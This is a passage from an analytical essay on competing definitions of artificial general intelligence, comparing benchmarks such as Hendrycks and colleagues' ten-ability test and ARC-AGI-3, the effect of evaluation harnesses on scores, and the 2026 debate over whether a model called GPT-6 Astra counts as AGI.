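Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult instead, and excluded the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults, which nobody has. Their standard still requires more schooling than Legg's. Its mathematics portion, for example, includes calculus, which most people can't do. A machine that couldn't do calculus might count as AGI for Legg but could not reach 100% on their scale.

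*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* includes a table of sample definitions. One of them may be the most demanding definition of AGI, since it requires an AI to perform every human cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans". Many people would call that superintelligence. OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans", without specifying which ones.

### Which tasks

Legg and Hendrycks both restrict AGI to mental tasks. So do Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. They argue that physical skills would make a system more general but are not required for AGI.

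Other people think that AGI must be able to do physical tasks. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI: working as a competent cook in any kitchen, understanding a movie, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues like attaching tests to a definition, but they doubt that these five are enough. A machine that passed them all might still be unable to do many other things that people do.

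Hendrycks and colleagues based their list on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came out of more than a century of mental testing. Psychologists used statistics to find which test results were correlated, and sorted abilities into broad groups. The ten on the list are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed.

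The test items are often easy for people. A machine might have to say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or recall the gist of a story. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately so that strength in one doesn't obscure weakness in another.

An advantage of this list is that psychologists developed the underlying theory with no stake in whether a machine would pass. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers argued about general intelligence for so long with so little reference to the people who study it in humans. But the theory is based on differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would not show up in the statistics, and a machine might lack that ability. Aguilera Briones raises another concern, that the tests may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person.

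Google DeepMind has since moved in the same direction. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes its own list of important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. It criticizes earlier efforts, which would include Google DeepMind's own, for not covering the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with human performance.

### Work that people pay for

OpenAI defined AGI as doing "most economically valuable work" better than humans, which avoids the question of which mental abilities matter. Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar idea before OpenAI existed. In a 2005 article, he described an "employment test", in which researchers would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines could do acceptably.

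Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million within several months. Legg objects that many people would fail this kind of test, while a trading program that could do nothing else might pass.

Morris and colleagues see it as a strength that OpenAI's definition doesn't depend on how the machine works inside and that it offers something to measure. But they worry that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, don't have a clear economic value. They also think that AGI should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anybody uses it. A machine barred by law from practising medicine, for instance, would be no less capable of it.

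Aguilera Briones adds that a machine can replace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's abilities. For example, a supermarket can replace cashiers with self-service checkouts that nobody considers intelligent.

What counts as economically valuable work may also change. When a machine can do a job for almost nothing, people stop paying much for it and find other work that machines can't do yet. Machines could therefore do more and more work and still fall short of "most economically valuable work" for a long time. Some forecasters avoid this problem by measuring against the jobs that existed at a fixed date. Aguilera Briones, for example, describes a threshold of being able to automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025.

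Taken literally, OpenAI's charter covers the work of plumbers and nurses as well as programmers. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is rather weak evidence, since a company can drop a line of research without changing its ultimate goal. But the two readings differ greatly, because a machine without a body could do most office work and still be unable to do most work overall.

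The charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", a condition most of the other definitions don't include. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses a definition close to OpenAI's, but emphasizes how well a system performs tasks and leaves out whether it pursues goals by itself.

### Most tasks or all of them

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems along two axes, performance (skill) and generality (breadth). They think looking for a single threshold is a mistake.

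On the scale proposed by Morris and colleagues, an Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso one reaches the 99th. A Superhuman system does better than everyone. Each rating can apply to narrow or general AI. For example, Siri is a Competent Narrow AI, and the first ChatGPT was an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI comes closest to what most people had meant by the term.

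A system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To be a Competent AGI, a system must match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, which presumably means matching the median translator at translation and the median accountant at accounting. No human could meet this standard, but a system can meet it while failing at many tasks, as long as it succeeds at most.

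Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI is probably the best match for Legg's definition, but a system could meet one standard and not the other. Legg mentions that AI systems have had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture is really bigger when one is further away. A system that couldn't do this but translated and programmed better than most professionals might well be a Competent AGI, yet it would fail Legg's test because people can typically do it. A system that could do everything a typical person can, but no job that needs training, might pass Legg's test and not qualify as Competent AGI.

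Another weakness of the scale is that it distinguishes five grades of AI performance but only two degrees of generality, "narrow" and "general", while real systems are often somewhere in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers graded levels of generality instead. It also observes that, to change society, a technology must not only be general but also keep improving, spread throughout the economy, and lead to other inventions.

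| Definition | Whom the machine has to match | What counts | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Nobody | Reward in every environment that a computer could simulate | No threshold |
| Chollet | People, with similar starting knowledge | Efficiency at learning new skills | No threshold |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Economically valuable work | Doing better at most of it |
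| Morris and colleagues (Competent AGI) | Adults with the relevant skill | Mental tasks, including learning new skills | The median, on most tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten groups of mental abilities | All of them |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical people | Mental tasks | No failure that testers can find |

### Value judgements

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that nobody can make these choices on technical grounds alone. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that anyone who applies the word both describes something and evaluates it. To define such a word, people have to decide what is worth having, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find decisions of this kind throughout the definitions of AGI.

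Some of these value judgments are easy to spot. The paper argues that OpenAI's definition assumes that work without economic value is less valuable in general. Others are less obvious. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, although they admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy. They must have considered these abilities less important than, say, translation, but they didn't explain why.

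Legg and Hutter's abstract formula also involves a judgement, because it measures how well an agent gets rewards, whatever the rewards are for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, could be extremely intelligent in this sense. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Researchers who defined it that way might try to build machines that object to bad instructions, whereas the usual definition encourages them to build machines that carry out any instructions well.

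Definitions usually apply to one machine at a time, too. Bostrom has compared machines with the combined intellect of humanity, and he counts firms and academic communities as ways of increasing intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think it plausible that researchers would build very different systems if they were trying to match groups of people. They don't describe these systems and admit that they are hard to picture.

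They also distrust attempts to be neutral. Morris and colleagues present their levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best scale for one of these purposes may not be the best for the others. Someone who mainly fears human extinction would want a different scale from someone who mainly worries about the harm AI already does.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are a bit unfair when they call Morris and colleagues' exclusion of physical tasks "unexplained". Morris and colleagues do give reasons, though thin ones. They say that most other definitions leave physical tasks out and that robots lag behind other kinds of AI.

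The paper's main point seems right, but it doesn't make defining AGI hopeless. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard value judgements as flaws. They want researchers to make them openly and let more people take part. Health also involves value judgements, yet doctors can still measure blood pressure. Similarly, people who disagree about whether AGI should include making coffee can still agree on whether a particular robot has made it.

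### Whether evidence can settle the argument

Aguilera Briones goes further and argues that better evidence about what machines can do will not by itself settle whether they are AGI. People usually assume that rival definitions are rough estimates of the same thing and will converge as the science matures. But Aguilera Briones says that DeepMind's levels, the psychological list and Chollet's learning efficiency "are three quantities." Better instruments can settle a disagreement about how far away the moon is, but not one between a person measuring its distance and a person measuring its weight.

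The paper's main example is a common argument that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. If AGI means doing better on a broad selection of tasks, the argument could be right, depending on the selection. If AGI means matching the adult in all ten groups of abilities, the argument was wrong about the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Both sides seem to be applying the same standard because they refer to a "well-educated adult", but showing that AI is even better at mathematics wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.

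Aguilera Briones also grades the leading definitions on how well they could support an official ruling that AGI has arrived. The five criteria include whether a definition specifies the comparison with humans precisely and whether its meaning stays the same over time. No definition gets top marks on all five. The definition that only requires outperforming humans on some set of tasks does worst, largely because the person making the claim can choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones did the grading alone and says that independent evaluators still need to check it.

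The argument is strongest while machines meet some definitions and miss others, because if a machine met all of them, nobody would have to choose between them. Legg guesses that within some years AI will be able to do so many different things that people will simply call it AGI and mostly stop arguing. Aguilera Briones could reply that governments and companies may have to make decisions before then, and that whoever picks the definition in the meantime has considerable power over those decisions.

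Researchers may not need a single definition. Morris and colleagues think their levels of AGI cover most existing definitions. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at the Emerging level, those of Legg, Suleyman and Murray Shanahan at the Competent level, and OpenAI's at the Virtuoso level. Shanahan, for example, defines AGI as unspecialized AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". On this view, people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived are often talking about different levels of it.

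Definitions of AGI don't all fit on a single scale. Chollet's isn't among the nine that Morris and colleagues review, and it would be hard to place on their scale, which measures performance and treats learning as one more task. But different definitions sometimes point to the same research. Legg lists learning on the job among the main things that AI systems still did badly in late 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories, and Chollet's definition centers on learning. A laboratory that solved this problem would have made progress under all three definitions, even if its researchers disagreed about which was correct.

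Forecasts also give this view some support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that predicted dates have moved earlier under several different definitions, though by very different amounts. It also finds that people who share a definition and look at the same data often still disagree about when AGI will arrive, so definitions account for only part of the disagreement, and the rest is about the world. Legg, however, sometimes finds that people whose predicted dates differ from his agree with him about what is going to happen and are only using the word differently.

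Aguilera Briones accepts that people who want a shared vocabulary for their work can tolerate a vague term. Regulators, and companies whose contracts depend on whether AGI has been achieved, need a definition that a system either meets or does not.

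## What capability tests show about whether the name already applies

To find out whether a machine meets a definition of AGI, someone has to turn the definition into a test and run it. This work is well advanced for two definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues score machines on ten mental abilities, and the ARC-AGI tests grew out of Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning. Both produce a percentage score that depends a good deal on how the machine remembers things.

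### How GPT-5 got 57%

Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among smaller abilities. Vision, for example, consists of perception (4 points), producing images and video (3), visual reasoning (2) and searching a complicated picture (1). A grader tests the machine on questions of each kind, awards the points and adds them up.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
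|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Working out unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds and images |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | Mostly making things up |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Reasoning about shapes, among other things |
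| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music and the sounds of words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times and handling a mouse |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored three points out of ten for speed, although chatbots can write an essay in seconds. It earned those points for reading, writing and arithmetic, and lost the other seven on tasks such as reacting to a signal or drawing circles quickly with a mouse. All ten abilities have the same weight, so the seven points it lost count as much as the seven it earned for reasoning about new problems.

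Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. But graders have to use their judgement, so two graders may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead. A machine could score 90% with no ability to store long-term memories, which would be a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

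The newest score on the project's web page is still GPT-5's 57%, although OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Before the latest one came out, Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that let it work as an agent. But he highly doubted that it would reach 100%.

### One model, two scores

The earlier ARC-AGI tests used puzzles with coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan a way to win. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore counts how many actions a player needs. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the standard for each level is the median number of actions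 among the people who finished it.

AI systems improved quickly on these tests. By November 2025, the best of 1,455 teams in a contest on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, had reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were much lower at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

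The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that shows it the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of its own past it can see. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* explained why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. Like other recent models, Sol writes out private reasoning before it acts. ARC Prize's harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so Sol had to figure out the game again each turn from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

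OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning, and when the history grew too long, it replaced the old part with a summary. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in its model scoring well, but ARC Prize found a similar result when it ran Astra both ways.

| How hard Astra was set to think | Standard harness | Harness that kept its reasoning |
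|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once Astra could keep its earlier thinking, setting it to think harder about each move made almost no difference. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

People often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made the same mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. OpenAI's draft announcement to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the published version gave 99.9%. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI seems to have switched from the result at maximum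 effort to the best result at any setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves.

It isn't obvious which score is right. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems unfair to compare them with a machine that can't. But the standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model write notes to itself, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The standard score is better for comparing models. The higher score seems more relevant to whether anyone has built a system that can learn such games, as long as the whole system gets the credit. Harnesses can also greatly raise the scores of other models. The Next Web reports that one built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2%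 to clearing every level.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't represent typical human performance, either. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average is probably this low because the standard for each level comes only from people who finished it, while the average includes those who got stuck. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness, though ARC Prize tested it on a different set of games.

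The same issue affects the score for long-term memory in the ten-ability test. One sample question tests whether the machine can recall a grocery list. An assistant that had saved the list in a file could answer it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength in one area that hides a weakness in another, and they argue that such workarounds fail on tasks that take days or weeks.

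Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disagrees. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he treats the question of whether memories are stored inside the model or in a scratchpad as a detail. He cares whether the system learns and adapts, and he says that writing things down has worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. He has a point, since people keep diaries and shopping lists too. But a person who could form no new memories and relied entirely on a notebook would have trouble learning a trade, which is closer to what worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

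ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone. Its staff had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to win, but Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. They still don't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI.

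### The claims of September 2026

Brockman said in April 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected an AGI that would still be jagged but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. At the press conference for Astra's release, he said that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that it "might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In the Stratechery interview, he said that "we're into the AGI era now" but would not say which model was the first AGI, because it might have been the one before Astra or might be the one after.

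He also said that OpenAI had imagined a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, and that it hasn't worked out that way. The company was more cautious than its president and did not call the model AGI in its launch posts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by calling the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and then reports test scores.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." He was replying to the head of the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which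 he called for extreme caution and predicted voluntary slowdowns.

Huang's financial interest in his claim doesn't make it wrong, but his earlier statements are a bigger problem. In March 2026, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Fridman had defined it as AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang then qualified his claim, noting that Fridman hadn't said the company must last forever and putting the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call covering the quarter that ended in August, he described the AGI milestone as senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. If he was right in March, AGI can't have arrived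 with Astra in September.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence or definitions and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Investors seem to have been unmoved. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists would expect approaching explosive growth to affect real interest rates. But interest rates would reflect what investors believe about the economy, and a machine could match people years before it changed anyone's expectations of growth.

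Independent tests also make it hard to say that AGI began with Astra in particular. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index, on which Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind a model from Anthropic. Astra did worse than Sol on customer support, reasoning about long documents, and workplace tasks from 44 occupations, but it was better at sustained office work and made up fewer facts. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its overall ability should probably say the same of Sol.

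### Seventy-six years of proposed tests

Four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society, which supports research in the field, compared Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's in 1950. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Others include Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test, and one in which a machine enrols as a student. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test that generates new environments automatically and adjusts to the subject's speed and ability.

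The AGI Society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and the Lovelace Test. It found strong results for Astra in several areas, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems. Nobody had evaluated Astra directly on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

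Within days of the two claims, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The report notes that an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalize and check it. The result shows a lot about AI in 2026, but abilities spread over two systems aren't enough to show that either one is general.

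One test on the list is a set of ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on in December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do fewer than eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If it can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Both agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

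Brundage wins his bet if a machine can do eight of ten tasks. Ordinary adults were expected to manage four of them: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, understanding a new novel, writing accurate obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require a human expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The last four are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-quality discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A machine that did the six easier tasks would still need two from the last group, a standard that hardly any human could meet.

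On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. This now looks too pessimistic. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are close to what the video game task requires, and even Sol had won a round of a commercial game released after its training data ended. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of work the last task requires, although the bet calls for success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A panel of judges that both men accept will make the final decision.

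### Astra against six definitions

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: does things that nobody directly trained it to do | Met | Astra learned unfamiliar games, and they think language models had met this standard by 2023 |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Untested outside games | Fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels |
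| Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI: matches the median skilled adult on most mental tasks | Untested | 97.6% on very hard mathematics and 59.3% on realistic office tasks, but neither score is a comparison with the median professional |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Untested | Their page gives no score for any model after GPT-5 |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not met if physical work counts; otherwise untested | Astra has no body; it scored 41.4% on automating office workflows |
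| Legg's minimal AGI: no failure that testers can find at anything people typically do | Untested | The scores from Astra's launch include nothing like the long test that Legg describes |

The office scores come from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, which also reports real progress by Astra on the charter's other condition, autonomy. Astra can fill in forms, do research online and install software largely by itself once it has a goal. OpenAI has the most to gain from showing that a model meets the charter's definition. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of workplace tasks that would have been directly relevant to whether Astra does.

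Several of the "untested" entries reflect what companies choose to measure. Developers publish scores on tests that a computer can run and mark cheaply, and comparing a system with "the median accountant" or "anything people typically do" takes a different kind of test. With enough money, someone could replace most of these entries with a yes or a no, but people would still have to choose which row to care about.

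### General already, or still missing something

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, would be content with the first row. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas thinks language models differ from chess programs, though both learn a single task, because predicting the next word well requires learning a great deal about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to do almost anything else. Language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, whereas a person who loses the power of speech after a brain injury may still play chess and compose music.

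Goertzel and Joscha Bach, two of the earliest users of the term AGI, don't think it applies to today's machines. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person, not the entire internet, and would learn and reason much better. This is a very high standard, because it requires a machine to surpass humans at what they do best, but it is the same kind of standard as Chollet's. Astra's 99.9% doesn't meet it, because nobody knows how much the model's vast training helped it with the games.

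Goertzel objects that Astra lacks a creative spark. He uses it and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. But Goertzel is a mathematician with decades of experience, so Astra may still be more capable than most people even if it never surprises him. The Navier–Stokes proof is also evidence against the broader claim that AI can't be original, though it doesn't show that Astra can be.

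Lists of what AI can't do go out of date quickly. Todd's list, from earlier in 2026, includes finishing a Pokémon game made for children, which the best models couldn't do. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a Pokémon game while seeing only what was on the screen. Other items may last longer, such as organizing a contractor to redecorate a bathroom or running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it.

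Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, takes a position in between. In November 2026, he tested Anthropic's newer model Claude Fable 5.2 for his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts in most of the mental work people do on computers, and concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI. He calls it "Jagged AGI".

Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. It worked out how to control the lights by reading the code of two apps, and wrote six games that worked the first time. It also read public agendas from 201 local governments and planned a business that would tell equipment salespeople about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business.

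Fable's failures were subtler than the invented facts and silly mistakes of earlier models. When Mollick asked for a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable produced an accurate but joyless website, then a childish game. Each problem took minutes to fix once Mollick complained, but Fable found none of them itself. Its research paper on the cost of registering a company had a clever design but ran to 182 pages, because Fable responded to every criticism by adding analysis and never cut anything.

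Mollick can't always tell whether a problem comes from the machine, his instructions or a difference in taste. His examples are one expert's impressions of tasks he chose, with no human doing the same work for comparison. Still, they illustrate a part of the "general" in AGI that test scores don't measure. All the tests above give the machine a task and mark the result, whereas an employee often has to notice that the work isn't good enough before anyone says so.

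### Whether the goalposts moved

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts. Deni Ellis Béchard describes this pattern in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. A friend told him that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. Instead, people have stopped seeing each achievement as important soon after a machine managed it. They stopped treating chess as a sign of thought once Deep Blue had won, and GPT-4 caused no great alarm when it outscored about nine in ten human candidates on a simulated bar exam. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that we keep redefining "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's distinction.

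The usual reply is that the old tests were poor proxies. Melanie Mitchell's warning about the bar exam also applies to chess. A skill that comes with many others in a person may come alone in a machine, as chess did in Deep Blue. Dropping chess as a test didn't change the goal, because hardly anyone had wanted a chess player for its own sake. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* now calls even the Turing test defunct.

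Dismissing a test as a poor proxy after a machine passes it is fair as long as the goal stays the same, but if doubters do this every time, no result can prove them wrong. The best safeguard is to say beforehand what a pass would mean. ARC Prize did this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, warning that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It already plans harder tests, perhaps of open-ended innovation, and says openly that it raises the difficulty as AI improves.

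Marcus and Brundage also set their standard in advance. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of helping to write the ten-ability definition and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in the bet. But the bet dates from December 2024, ten months before the definition, and Marcus had proposed most of the bet's contents even earlier. Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, since nobody needs to write a Pulitzer-quality book to count as generally intelligent. Marcus has therefore endorsed two standards, and a single machine could easily meet one and fail the other.

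In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", in which a judge can design any experience and doesn't reveal it to the machine in advance. He argues that this measures generality better than a predetermined set of questions, which developers can prepare for. But results would be harder to compare, since a machine might pass with one judge and fail with another.

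The standard for AGI can also become easier to meet. Fridman's test involved a billion-dollar company, and Huang answered that the company needn't last. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance to keep them separate, and that the leading companies are now trying to erase it.

The old standards were not always lower. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, tell a joke, play office politics, grease a car and have a fight, according to Scientific American. Astra can read Shakespeare and tell a joke, but it would need a body to grease a car or have a fight.

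## How surveys, contracts and laws treat the term

AGI has no settled definition, but many people have to use the term or find an alternative. Survey researchers either let respondents decide what it means or define their own milestone to use instead. OpenAI and Microsoft included the term in a contract and later removed it. Legislators have mostly used other terms.

### Answering without a definition

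In December 2024, the AI researcher Leo Gao asked 38 people in the halls of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, if they knew what AGI stood for. He had predicted to doubtful friends that half the people he asked wouldn't know. He reports in *My hobby*, on his blog nablatheta, that 63% got it right. Most of the others said they didn't know, but a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence" and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence".

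Gao deliberately did not ask what AGI meant, so people who consider it an empty buzzword could still answer. With only 38 people, chance could shift the figure by about 15 points either way. Some may have said no to hear what he would tell them, though he thought they seemed confused rather than dismissive. The figure is probably higher now, but it was surprisingly low for a conference where OpenAI and DeepMind had been presenting papers for years.

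Researchers who know the term will answer questions about it without a definition. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that gets computers to handle human language. They left AGI undefined because any definition would have drawn objections from some respondents, and told people to use the term as they thought the community should use it. They analyzed the answers of 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field.

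Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it. People who considered understanding AGI a priority were more likely to see progress towards it (74%, compared with 37% of the rest). The survey took place in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

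It is hard to know what the 57% were agreeing to. Two people with identical views about the models of 2022 could give opposite answers if one took AGI to mean a program that can hold a conversation about anything and the other took it to mean an artificial scientist. Michael and colleagues used the same method for the question of whether language models "understand" language. Many respondents commented that they would have preferred a definition, but only 3 to 5% rejected the questions as badly posed.

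*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 people from fields including machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents selected the criteria that mattered to their own use of the word "intelligence" from a list of 13, ten of which came with a short explanation. Among those ten, generalization, meaning success with new kinds of data and situations, was chosen most often, by 86% of respondents. Adaptability and reasoning were each chosen by 83%.

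In a survey by Højer and colleagues, people from different fields mostly chose the same answers, but they disagreed about machines. Only 29% considered current language models intelligent, with students more likely to say so than senior researchers (56% against 23%). When asked which creatures and machines on a list were intelligent, respondents' answers put language models between ants and amoebas.

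More than half of the respondents thought that the models lacked reasoning, and similar shares thought they lacked adaptability and the ability to generalize. This is some evidence that people who argue about machine intelligence disagree about the machines, not just about the meaning of a word. Better evidence could change those beliefs, and the models have improved greatly since the survey. But Højer and colleagues acknowledge that two people who both tick "reasoning" may have different things in mind.

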